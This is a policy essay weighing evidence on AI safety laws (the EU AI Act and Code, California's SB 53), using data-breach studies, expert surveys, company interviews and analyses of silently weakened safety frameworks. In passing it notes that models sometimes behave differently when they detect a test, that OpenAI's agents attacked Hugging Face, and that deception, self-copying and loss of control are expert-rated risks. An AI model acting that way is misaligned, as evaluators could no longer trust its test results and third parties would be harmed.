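*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission before and after states adopted a disclosure law, using data from 2002 to 2009 and states without such a law at the time as the comparison group. It found that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version estimated a 5.7% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%, so the true effect could be quite small.

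The main weakness is that the complaints come from the victims. A breach notice may prompt people to report thefts they would not otherwise have reported, which would hide part of the law's benefit. The complaints also include thefts with other causes, such as a lost wallet. The benefit may also have been brief. Romanosky and colleagues found a fall of about 3% one year after adoption but no clear effect at 18 months. They suggest that people stopped paying attention as the notices accumulated, and they cite a survey in which 44% of identity-theft victims had ignored theirs.

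Kesari compared individual provisions using the same complaint data over a longer period. For each state that adopted a provision, Kesari built a "synthetic control" by averaging states without the provision, weighted so that the average closely matched the adopting state's figures before adoption.

| Provision | Change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
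| Duty to notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Duty to notify credit-reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for notices | −9.3% |
| Right of consumers to sue | −3.4% |
| Notices required even for low-risk breaches | about +5% |

Each figure comes from a separate comparison, so we can't add them up to find the effect of a law with several of these provisions. A national company may also improve its security everywhere after one state changes its law, which would make the states look more alike and hide part of the law's effect.

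The table helps to explain why the earlier study found that stricter laws did no better than lenient ones. Romanosky and colleagues counted a law as strict if it required notices on weaker grounds, covered every kind of organisation and let individuals sue. In Kesari's results, forcing companies to disclose low-risk breaches raised the number of reports, and the right to sue lowered it only slightly. Sending the information to someone with the skill and resources to use it seems to have helped more.

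On this evidence, SB 53 is right to require developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office by a fixed deadline. The result for low-risk breaches is only weak support for the law's narrow definition of an incident, because a consumer who gets too many notices may ignore the one that matters, whereas a regulator can employ people to read minor reports and look for patterns. Minor reports can also show that a developer's controls are failing before anybody gets hurt.

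The idea that companies improve because they fear losing customers has less support. In 2014 the retailer Home Depot disclosed that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers from its customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied debit-card purchases at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks around the disclosure. Since the breach affected every store, they compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, with the 114 farther away. Customers near a Lowe's could easily have switched, but neither sales nor visits fell measurably at the 188 stores compared with the others.

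The sales figure is too imprecise to settle the matter, because its margin of error allows for a fall of about 15%. The figure for visits is more reliable and makes a fall of much more than 5% unlikely. This evidence covers only one retailer over a few months. But Home Depot's customers had a personal reason to be angry, since the thieves had their card numbers. A business that buys access to an AI model has less reason to leave over vague wording about biological weapons in the developer's framework.

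### Compliance without a safety gain

One study found no safety benefit from state laws that require notice of data breaches. According to George Mason University's *George Mason research reveals massive failures in U.S. cybersecurity laws* (2024), Brad Greenwood and Paul Vaaler used a public record of breaches from 2005 to 2019 to compare states before and after their laws took effect. They found that breaches became neither rarer nor smaller, and that the misuse of stolen data did not decline in the longer term. Greenwood and Vaaler suspect that the states' standards were too inconsistent and that too little of the information reached the public.

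However, a notification law also causes more breaches to be recorded, which can hide any that it prevents. Romanosky and colleagues therefore chose to study identity theft. Another study of the same laws, *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, followed individual companies and found significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect. The two results remain in conflict. The evidence suggests that these laws improved security modestly at best, and that a company's record of sending notices on time is weak evidence of how well it protects its data.

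### Why some rules worked better

The most direct evidence supports inspection, in which someone from outside the company examines the workplace itself and not only documents about it. Rules that require companies to write plans also need outside checks, because a company can write a plan without changing how it works. Citing a 2018 report by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, Coglianese and Crum warn that companies without continuing oversight may just "go through the motions".

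Regulation also benefits when people outside the company can measure the result, as they can with injuries that lead to insurance claims or toxic releases weighed in pounds. Publishing a simple measure can change companies' behavior even without an inspector's order. Romanosky and colleagues describe a study by Jin and Leslie in which restaurants' hygiene scores rose and food poisoning fell once the scores became public. In another, by Konar and Cohen, the companies whose share prices fell most after their toxic releases were published later cut their releases the most. Diners and investors could easily compare companies on these measures, but nobody can easily compare two AI safety frameworks that use different thresholds. Performance indicators that might have made this possible were removed from the Code during drafting.

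Regulators also have to understand what they are inspecting. A safety inspector can recognize a missing machine guard and knows what to do about it. A risk plan is harder to judge because its worst fault may be something the company left out, which a reviewer can notice only if they know roughly what a good plan contains.

These conditions are inferred from a few laws in very different fields, and none of the studies varied them one at a time. A study that randomly assigned some companies' risk plans to expert review and left others unread would be much stronger evidence.

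### How AI differs

The AI laws cover very few companies. METR counted only twelve developers with a published safety framework at the end of 2025, so a study on the scale of the Californian one is impossible. Suppose these developers reported 30 serious incidents a year in total and a new rule cut that rate by 10% (both figures are invented). Because the number of incidents varies by chance from year to year, researchers would need about 1,500 incidents before the rule and nearly as many after it to have a good chance of detecting the cut. Collecting them would take about 50 years on each side.

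There is also no good comparison group. A juice factory or a chemical plant operates in one state, but an AI developer usually sells the same model in every state. If California's SB 53 makes a developer safer, customers in Texas benefit too, so comparing the two states would not show the law's effect.

A small number of companies is an advantage for the regulator. California's inspectors could visit only a sample of workplaces, but the AI Office could give each major provider its own team to read every report and learn the company's methods over several years.

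The speed at which AI models change makes that harder. A machine guard that an inspector approves this year will probably still be in use next year, but a developer may replace its best model within months. A duty to plan suits these conditions better than a fixed technical rule, but evidence that a developer handled its previous model well is less useful if the next one is much more capable.

The harms that the AI laws target are also rarer and more extreme than those in the studies. Employers bear part of the cost of everyday injuries, so they have their own reason to follow safety rules. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. An AI developer that prevents a biological attack mostly saves other people from loss, so an inspector's advice may achieve little without the power to enforce it.

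AI models also have no agreed measure of safety comparable to pounds of toxic chemicals released, partly because models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test.

The evidence from other hazardous industries applies best to the Code's security requirements. An inspector can check whether a company keeps a register of the devices that hold its model weights, and a hired team can try to steal the weights. The evidence applies least well to loss of control, where there is no history of disasters to learn from and experts don't agree on which precautions would prevent one.

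### The case for leashes

Coglianese, a law professor, and Crum, a computer scientist, argue that these same features of AI make management-based regulation the best choice. They compare fixed rules to the guardrails on a road, which work because engineers know where the road goes. AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for a regulator to know its course in advance. They compare management-based regulation to a leash, which lets a dog explore but protects other people only while somebody holds it.

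Their argument begins with the regulator's lack of knowledge. AI models differ in their design, training data and uses, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have listed more than 1,000 risks associated with them. Even a rule that sounds obviously right can fail. If a law banned developers from using data on race, for example, a model could still learn to discriminate from postcodes, and the developer might find the discrimination harder to detect.

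Under management-based rules, the company would describe what its AI tool is for and how it could fail, test the tool, correct the problems it finds and repeat the cycle. Regulators could inspect the records, and outside auditors could check that the company follows its own procedures. Coglianese and Crum want stricter oversight of systems that are more dangerous or have a bad record, which could include more frequent monitoring or even a requirement that a regulator approve the plan. They also accept a few fixed rules where the right response is clear. For example, a law could require a chatbot to offer a crisis hotline to someone who asks how to harm themselves.

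This is a good argument against regulating AI mainly through detailed technical rules. It is a weaker argument for existing laws, because the approach Coglianese and Crum propose depends on continuing oversight. They say that results are "never guaranteed" and that some form of auditing will be necessary. SB 53 requires a plan but not an audit. The Code comes closer to what they describe, although a developer does not need the AI Office's approval before a release.

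A deeper objection to having companies write their own plans is that regulators who know too little about AI to write good rules may also know too little to recognise a bad plan. The developer has more information, chooses what to test and writes the report, so regulators could accept a confident report that they have no way to challenge, and their supervision would then be ineffective.

This objection is only partly right, because an official doesn't need much expertise to compare the plans and ask one developer why it omits a test that the others run. But comparison doesn't help when all the companies have overlooked the same danger or all find it expensive to address. The regulator then needs people who could run the developers' tests themselves.

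One of Coglianese and Crum's examples shows how oversight can exist only on paper. In 2018 a self-driving test car in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the street at night. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't work out what she was. They suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. That is plausible, but the car already had a human supervisor to take over if the system failed, and she was allegedly watching television on her phone. A plan that listed a supervisor would have looked adequate to anyone who only read it.

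The cycle of planning, testing and correcting also works only if the mistakes are survivable. A juice producer can revise its plan after an outbreak, and a factory can fit a guard after an injury. An AI developer may not get the chance to correct its plan after its model helps cause an epidemic. This is a reason to add a few fixed limits at the most dangerous points, which Coglianese and Crum's approach allows. For example, a law could let developers choose their safeguards against biological misuse but forbid the release of a model above a given capability level until independent testers had tried and failed to break those safeguards. The state would have to define that level and decide how hard the testers must try, so it would still need some of the expertise that management-based regulation is meant to make unnecessary.

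## What experts and regulated companies expect from the rules

Most AI experts who answered a 2024 survey wanted independent testers to check a model before its release. European companies that have to follow the AI Act talk more about paperwork and about who is responsible when one firm modifies another's model. Researchers can collect these expectations and complaints through surveys and interviews long before anyone can count accidents, but the answers depend a good deal on who replies and cannot show whether the rules reduce risk.

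### How experts rated 27 safety measures

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to take a survey, and 76 completed it. The survey covered 27 measures, from risk assessments to rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons and other threats to public health, and harmful bias. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each risk. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

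Incident reporting received the highest individual ratings. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% of the experts agreed that it would be effective. Agreement ranged from 70% to 86% for risk assessments before release, and from 62% to 87% for outside audits before release. Almost two-thirds of the experts included audits among their ten measures. The exact order means little, because the difference between 87% and 91% is only about three people.

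The experts were more divided on other measures. Agreement on filtering what goes into and comes out of a model ranged from 51% to 84% across the four risks. Their comments suggest that this is because a filter can recognise a viral genome more easily than biased advice. Agreement ranged from 51% to 78% on danger thresholds set by a third party, which would oblige a company to stop developing or releasing a model that crossed them. Several experts doubted that a company would stop while its competitors continued. Even the popular measures had critics. Some experts pointed out that auditors had no standard methods for many risks, and some feared that outside evaluations would become "rubber stamps".

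Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to rate each measure as if the law demanded it, companies carried it out properly and a capable regulator checked on them. This was a sensible way to compare the measures, but it assumes much of what we want to find out about the AI Act and SB 53. An expert could rate audits highly and still expect the audits under an actual law to fail. The percentages also don't show how much safer a measure would make us, since an expert who expects it to cut a risk by a tenth and one who expects it to cut the risk by half can both choose "strongly agree".

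For each measure, at least 91% of survey respondents did not tick "not feasible". Uuk and colleagues counted all of them as considering the measure technically feasible, including any who answered "I don't know". Only 24 respondents commented on feasibility, and some had serious doubts, for instance about techniques for making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

Only six respondents worked in industry. About one in nine people invited from that sector responded, compared with more than a quarter of the academics and non-profit staff. People who build these models know most about what would go wrong in practice, so having so few of them may make the results too optimistic. The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for the AI Act to cover general-purpose models. All the experts rated all four risks, although only 12 specialised in chemical, biological, radiological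 and nuclear risks. Loss of control was not one of the four, so the survey provides little evidence about the kind of failure that caused alarm in California in 2026.

### Which of these measures the laws require

Uuk and colleagues recommend eight measures, based on the ratings and on how often experts chose them for their ten. The laws cover some of them much better than others:

| Measure | Experts who agreed, by risk | AI Act with the Code | SB 53 |
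|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of incidents, near misses and security threats | 70–91% | Serious incidents; no deadline for near misses | Narrowly defined critical safety incidents |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Required | Developer follows its own framework and publishes a summary |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62–87% | Outside testing, with two exceptions | Not required |
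| Outside check of the company's testing methods | 63–83% | No separate duty | Not required |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the Act | Covers employees who work on these risks |
| Risk committees, internal auditors and similar structures | 59–79% | Company assigns responsibility for systemic risks | Framework describes internal governance |
| Danger thresholds set by a third party | 51–78% | Company sets its own | Company sets its own |
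| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% | One of several possible safeguards | Not required |

The largest gap in both laws is the third-party threshold. SB 53 also requires neither of the two outside checks that the experts favoured.

Both laws require incident reporting, but in a narrower form than the experts rated. Several experts compared it to aviation, where airlines report near misses so that others can learn from them, and stressed that AI companies should do the same. Neither law has companies report near misses for that purpose, so we can't treat the 91% as support for either law's reporting duty.

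### How much risk experts think would remain

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to estimate the chance that each of 24 AI risks would, within five years, cause a catastrophe such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They used the Delphi method, in which people give estimates and reasons anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their estimates.

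If companies and governments carried on as before, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance above 10%. With "pragmatic mitigations", only five stayed above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, and dangerous capabilities such as deception and self-copying. The lower count is not necessarily strong support for regulation, because it treats a fall from 11% to 9% the same as a fall to almost nothing. Even with the mitigations, all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

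These percentages are hard to take literally. If the 24 risks were independent, a 5% chance of each would mean a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years, even with the mitigations. But the categories overlap a lot, since a model helping someone make a biological weapon could count under two of them. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe and do not claim that the estimates are calibrated.

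The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models already applied when the panel answered, and Newsom had signed SB 53 or was about to, so the scenario of carrying on as before included some regulation. The difference between the two scenarios is therefore better evidence that experts think further precautions would help than that the existing laws have helped.

### What European organisations told interviewers

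The people who have to comply with the AI Act know more than experts do about what it requires of them. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) reports on 15 interviews from September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, paid for the study. The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, supported it and helped find participants.

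The participants came from civil-society groups and from companies in fields such as banking, health care, car manufacturing and legal services. Those quoted by name include the software company SAP, BMW, the bank N26 and the translation company DeepL. This sample is useful for studying how European businesses experience the Act as a whole, but poor for studying the duties on models with systemic risk, because most of these companies build on other firms' models or sell specialised products, while the strictest duties fall on a handful of mostly American developers.

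Most participants supported the Act's aims. SAP preferred one European law to 27 national ones. An association of small digital companies said that clear definitions gave legal certainty to businesses and confidence to consumers. A civil-society representative valued the bans on certain uses because they steer start-ups away from products that Europe doesn't want. Even the companies that complained mostly wanted clearer guidance, finished technical standards and more time, although a few objected to the whole approach.

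The interviews also contain some evidence of how companies have acted. Tiplu, which makes medical software, had spent about 18 months working out with one of its developers what the Act meant for its internal processes. Larger companies had set up formal compliance systems. Customers had begun to put clauses about the Act into their tenders, though these were often vague. But a representative of Empion, a recruitment-technology company, said that documentation had always been part of its engineering, so the law may have changed little in that respect.

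Hacker and colleagues also heard of companies that deliberately delayed compliance until there was someone to enforce it. The Empion representative complained that firms that took the Act seriously were spending money while others ignored it. The race models describe this situation. Fifteen interviews can show that such behaviour exists but not how common it is.

### Complaints about general-purpose models

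The clearest problem with the rules for general-purpose models concerns fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. A company that modifies a model heavily enough becomes its provider under the Act. BMW pointed out that it would then have duties only the original developer could really fulfil, such as explaining how the model's training respected copyright or how well the model resists cyberattacks. A legal-technology company that adapts a model for each country didn't know when an adapted version would count as a new model and lose the extra time the Act allows for older ones.

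The Commission's threshold of a third of the original training compute spares most businesses this problem, but the guidelines that set it don't bind the courts. Hacker and colleagues propose that companies below the threshold check whether their changes have made the model more dangerous. They also want a company that modifies a model to have the right to run the same inputs through the original, to find out which version caused a harmful output. These are the researchers' own proposals, not findings from the interviews.

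The Empion representative called the Code "a good start" but wanted something like a 20-page brochure. The representative also put the AI Act at about a thousand pages, whereas the official English text has 144. A recruitment company like Empion can ignore the Code's long safety and security chapter. Some of the anxiety about the rules seems to come from companies that don't know which rules apply to them. Clearer guidance could remove that burden without weakening any safety duty.

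### Complaints about the rest of the Act

Most of the criticism was about "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, which have separate rules. Companies could not tell whether their products were high-risk, and many member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would supervise them. N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment, the check before a high-risk system goes on sale, overlapped by about 90% with German rules on risk management in banks. Tiplu said that human oversight was the only really new requirement for a company in its position.

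If so, these duties cost less than companies feared but also add less safety, because companies were already doing much of the required work. Repeating it for a second authority is still a waste. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed the high-risk duties, as many companies wanted. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil-rights organisation, had argued against a delay. He expected authorities to be lenient at first anyway, and thought a formal pause would prevent them from acting even against deliberate and serious violations.

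These complaints are not a reason to drop the duties on the most capable models. A bank's trouble with overlapping audits is irrelevant to whether a developer should test a model for biological capabilities. In political debate, however, people easily turn complaints about one part of the AI Act into arguments against all of it.

### What compliance costs

The interviewees described the burden of compliance mostly as staff and time. There is no reliable total cost for the Code or SB 53, but a rough calculation shows which developers the cost would affect most. Suppose a company needs 20 people to comply, each costing $250,000 a year, for a total of $5 million a year. Suppose also that it rents chips for $2 an hour each, and that each chip sustains the 4×10¹⁴ operations a second assumed earlier.

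A training run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would then cost about $139 million, and the compliance team would add less than 4%. At Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the run would cost about $14 million and the team would add 36%. The real figures could be quite different, but a fixed cost will always burden the smallest covered developer most. This is a much stronger argument for simpler procedures near the European threshold than for exempting the largest models.

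Companies would bear some of these costs without a law. OpenAI strengthened security for training and testing its models after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the changes caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Only the spending that a law adds should count as a cost of regulation.

### Delayed and withheld releases

Companies sometimes keep AI products out of Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU a forthcoming model that could handle images as well as text, because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. The same summer, Apple postponed its Apple Intelligence features there. Both decisions had some downside for European users and businesses, but neither is good evidence about the rules for general-purpose models, which did not apply until a year later. Meta's main difficulty was with data-protection law, and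 Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

The interviews offer weaker evidence about the AI Act itself. Companies reported longer development times, and some avoided high-risk products. The Empion representative said many customers were hesitant but that the company was not losing deals because of it. This remark is more informative than most of the complaints, since a company that wants lighter rules has little reason to understate their effect on its business.

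A delay may also be the intended effect of the law. If a developer holds back a model because outside testers have broken its safeguards, the delay reduces sales but avoids a danger. To distinguish this from a delay caused by paperwork, we would need to know the developer's reason, and developers have an interest in blaming the regulator. If a company withholds a dangerous model only from Europe, somebody could still use it elsewhere to start an epidemic that reaches Europe, so Europeans would lose the product but remain exposed to much of the risk.

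### Small companies and open models

Large companies can give the AI Act to their lawyers, but in small ones the job often falls to an engineer who already has other work. Several interviewees said that small firms might avoid AI for this reason. The strictest duties don't apply to most small firms, but a start-up that sells a high-risk product may need a regulatory specialist before it has any income.

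Some of the measures in the survey by Uuk and colleagues, including identity checks on users and limits on fine-tuning, depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Experts noted that these measures would not work for models whose weights anyone can download, because people could run the models on their own computers. A strict duty to prevent misuse could therefore make it hard to publish the weights of a very capable model. Whether that would be good or bad depends on how dangerous the model is. One expert strongly opposed forcing open models to close.

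The AI Act's documentation exemption for open models helps their developers but can hurt the companies that build on them. A legal-technology firm said it had no real insight into how open models were trained, which made it extremely difficult to comply when it used one in a high-risk product. The information is still required, so the exemption shifts the work of providing it from the developer to a customer who lacks it.

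### Whether the rules protect the largest companies

Because of the same fixed costs, some people claim that regulation protects established companies from competition. Interviewees said that customers already preferred large suppliers such as Microsoft because they expected those companies to comply. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control systems company AI Squared, made a similar argument about OpenAI's support for a stronger SB 53. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff and monitoring could create a "moat" around established developers, but he also thought that the protections might be necessary. Stricter rules could bring his own company more customers.

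The claim is weak for SB 53 as it stands, because the revenue threshold exempts newcomers from most of the duties. Europe has no such threshold, so a young company with one expensive model has the same duties there as Google. The claim is more plausible there, although a company that can pay for such a model is not a typical small business.

None of this evidence measures competition. The interviews record what companies expected in the autumn of 2025, when the rules for general-purpose models were only weeks old and the high-risk rules had not started. An annual count of the developers training models just above and just below each threshold would be better evidence. If new companies began to stop just short of 10²⁵ FLOP while established ones went far beyond it, the European rules would probably be part of the reason.

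## Whether published safety commitments changed once they had legal force

Safety frameworks are public, so researchers can compare what a company promised before a law took effect with what it promised afterwards. When developers revised their frameworks, they weakened far more of their existing commitments than they strengthened, both before and after SB 53 took effect. The laws probably caused a few of the changes, and not all of these made the commitments stricter.

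### What the frameworks promised in 2025

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% if it deals with the criterion reasonably well but leaves important gaps, and 100% if it could hardly do better. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a loose one ("we may consider").

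Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, is demanding. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve companies had written for each criterion.

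| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The frameworks did best on procedure. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. None reached 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept, and all twelve scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

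These scores measure what companies have written, so a careless company with a detailed document would score higher than a careful one with a short document. xAI, for example, had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. A draft of the framework also contained capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. xAI left the thresholds out of the final framework, which it published that August, before SB 53 became law.

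### Transparency scores and safety grades

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a broader measure of how much companies disclose about their models, from the training data to the effects on users. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

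Changes in method partly explain the fall in scores in 2025. Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the researchers added indicators, made several old ones harder and scored four companies for the first time. Two of those four came last. Mistral lost 37 points, but it did not submit its own report in 2025, and companies that submitted one scored considerably higher. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

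Wan and colleagues scored companies that signed the EU's Code slightly higher than those that did not, mostly because signatories disclosed more about matters such as their usage policies. This is weak evidence that the Code made signatories more open, because they finished scoring before October 2025, when the European duties were at most two months old. Companies also chose whether to sign, and those with less to hide may have found signing easier.

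In July 2026, a panel of experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using 37 indicators in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+ and that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI and Anthropic had shared the top grade in December 2025, also a C+, according to a Los Angeles Times article on Magzter. The top grade therefore did not improve in the first six months of SB 53.

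Lower in the ranking, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The AI Act applies to both companies, so it cannot by itself explain why they moved in opposite directions. In its summary, the Future of Life Institute contrasts Mistral's last place with Europe's leading role in AI safety regulation. But ranking companies by home country does not test the Act, because it covers every provider that sells a model in Europe, including the three companies with the best grades.

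The grades are partly a matter of judgement, and the institute campaigns for AI regulation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped their published pause commitments.

### Changes that companies did not announce

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of developers' safety frameworks one commitment at a time, because a yearly score can stay the same when a company drops one promise and adds another. It covers twelve revisions by seven developers and 710 commitments, including new ones. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds the company, what the company discloses or what happens as a result. For example, replacing "will" with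 "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not.

Zhu then looked at the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, to see whether a reader would learn about each change. There were three possible results:

- **Announced.** Meta's framework had a "Do not release" rule for models above its high-risk threshold. Meta stated in its changelog that it had replaced this with "Deploy with mitigations".
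- **Partly announced.** Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, with a doubling of the pace as an example. The new version had no number. DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, so readers knew that the definitions had changed but not that this one had become vaguer.
- **Silent.** OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. The next version contained only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned this.

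The strict "silent revision rate" is the share of material changes that the company announced only partly or not at all. The lenient rate is the share it did not mention at all. If a company makes ten material changes and announces four fully, three partly and three not at all, its strict rate is 60% and its lenient rate is 30%.

The real figures are close to these. Zhu found 392 material changes in the eight revisions for which the developer published an account. The strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate was 30%. The other four were by xAI, which published no account of them. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

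Across all twelve revisions, 306 existing commitments changed materially. Of these, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Those 230 were about 43% of all the commitments in the earlier versions, and roughly as many stayed the same. The developers also added 173 new commitments, which are not included in the 75% figure. If every addition counts as a strengthening, about 250 commitments were strengthened and 230 were weakened, removed or moved. These totals don't measure how much each change mattered, because a new promise to hold a workshop and a lost promise to stop training each count as one.

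Companies were also less open about weakening promises than about strengthening them. By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies thus mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often, but were less likely to make clear that a promise had become weaker. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may just pay more attention to what they have added.

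### How reliable the coding is

Zhu did the first round of coding with help from a Claude model, then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually. The same model coded all the rows three more times, and Zhu re-examined 249 rows where at least one of these runs differed from the existing codes. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 rows.

These two models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and whether it weakened the commitment. They agreed less on whether the company had announced the change. Their agreement on that question was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was "announced" or "partly announced".

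No other person coded the documents independently. The models all belong to one family, so they could share the same mistakes, and their maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. When Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, so that figure depends heavily on how the coder reads the rules. The strict rate and the share of weakenings are easier to trust because they changed little, from 67% to 64% and from 77% to 75%.

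Whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment can be debatable. Meta's new rule forbids release unless Meta has strong additional evidence that its safeguards withstand attacks and reduce the risk to a moderate level, although it sounds weaker than "Do not release". Zhu counted commitments that became stricter in some ways and looser in others as weaker. Excluding these 54, 70% of the changes are weakenings.

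### Before and after SB 53

In revisions made before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% in later revisions. The strict silent revision rate rose from 60% to 67%. The table shows the revisions behind these figures, except for two small ones xAI made in 2025.

| Developer | Date of new version | Changes that weakened a commitment | Strict silent revision rate |
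|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | 82% | 56% |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 94% | 57% |
| xAI | August 2025 | 63% | No account |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | 74% | 75% |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | 69% | 86% |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | 93% | 67% |
| Meta | April 2026 | 46% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | 38% | 48% |
| xAI | June 2026 | 71% | No account |
| Naver | July 2026 | 73% | 71% |

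These totals mostly reflect which companies revised their frameworks in each period. Without Anthropic, the share of weakenings would have fallen from 76% to 60%. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an account of a revision in both periods. DeepMind's second revision weakened a smaller share of commitments and disclosed more of its changes than its first, while Anthropic's did the reverse.

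The later figures also leave out Anthropic's four short revisions between April and July 2026. Anthropic published a redline for each, a copy with every change marked. Zhu checked one of them and found only five material changes, all marked. The dividing date fits California's law better than Europe's, because the AI Act's duties already applied when DeepMind published its September 2025 version.

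xAI's revision of June 2026 made 44 material changes, and Zhu found no public account of it. SB 53 requires published reasons only for a material change, and does not define "material". Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law. The attorney general could look into this without any access to the company's models, since both versions are public.

### Signs of the law in the wording

In the examples Zhu quotes, only Microsoft gives regulation as the reason for a specific change. In its 2025 framework, Microsoft promised to discuss how to improve the document every six months. In the 2026 version, it promises to do so at least every twelve months, a change it made "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the Code both call for a yearly review. Microsoft seems to have relaxed its voluntary promise to match the legal minimum.

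xAI's framework became more like a legal text and less specific at the same time. The December 2025 version had a measurable condition for releasing a model, which was that it must be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on a test called MASK. That was a lenient limit, but outsiders could check it. In the June 2026 version, xAI instead promises to apply acceptance criteria to each systemic risk with a margin of security. This resembles the Code's language, but the number has gone.

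### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. The October 2024 version replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if the required safeguards were not ready. Zhu found no mention of this change in the changelog. Anthropic kept a narrower pledge that if a model in training became as capable as one that required stricter security, the company would stop training until that security was in place.

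Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic was open about this change, writing that it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable" for one company acting alone. This fits the race models. But Anthropic's account of the revision, at more than 14,000 words, fully disclosed only 28 of the 86 material changes. It left out, for example, that the company had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic had published a redline of its previous revision but not of this much larger one.

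SB 53 had been in force for eight weeks, but it did not prevent these changes because developers may rewrite their frameworks. If the old policy had been Anthropic's framework under the law, Anthropic would have risked a penalty of up to $1 million by continuing a training run on 23 February that the policy required it to pause. Two days later, the same run would have been lawful under the new policy.

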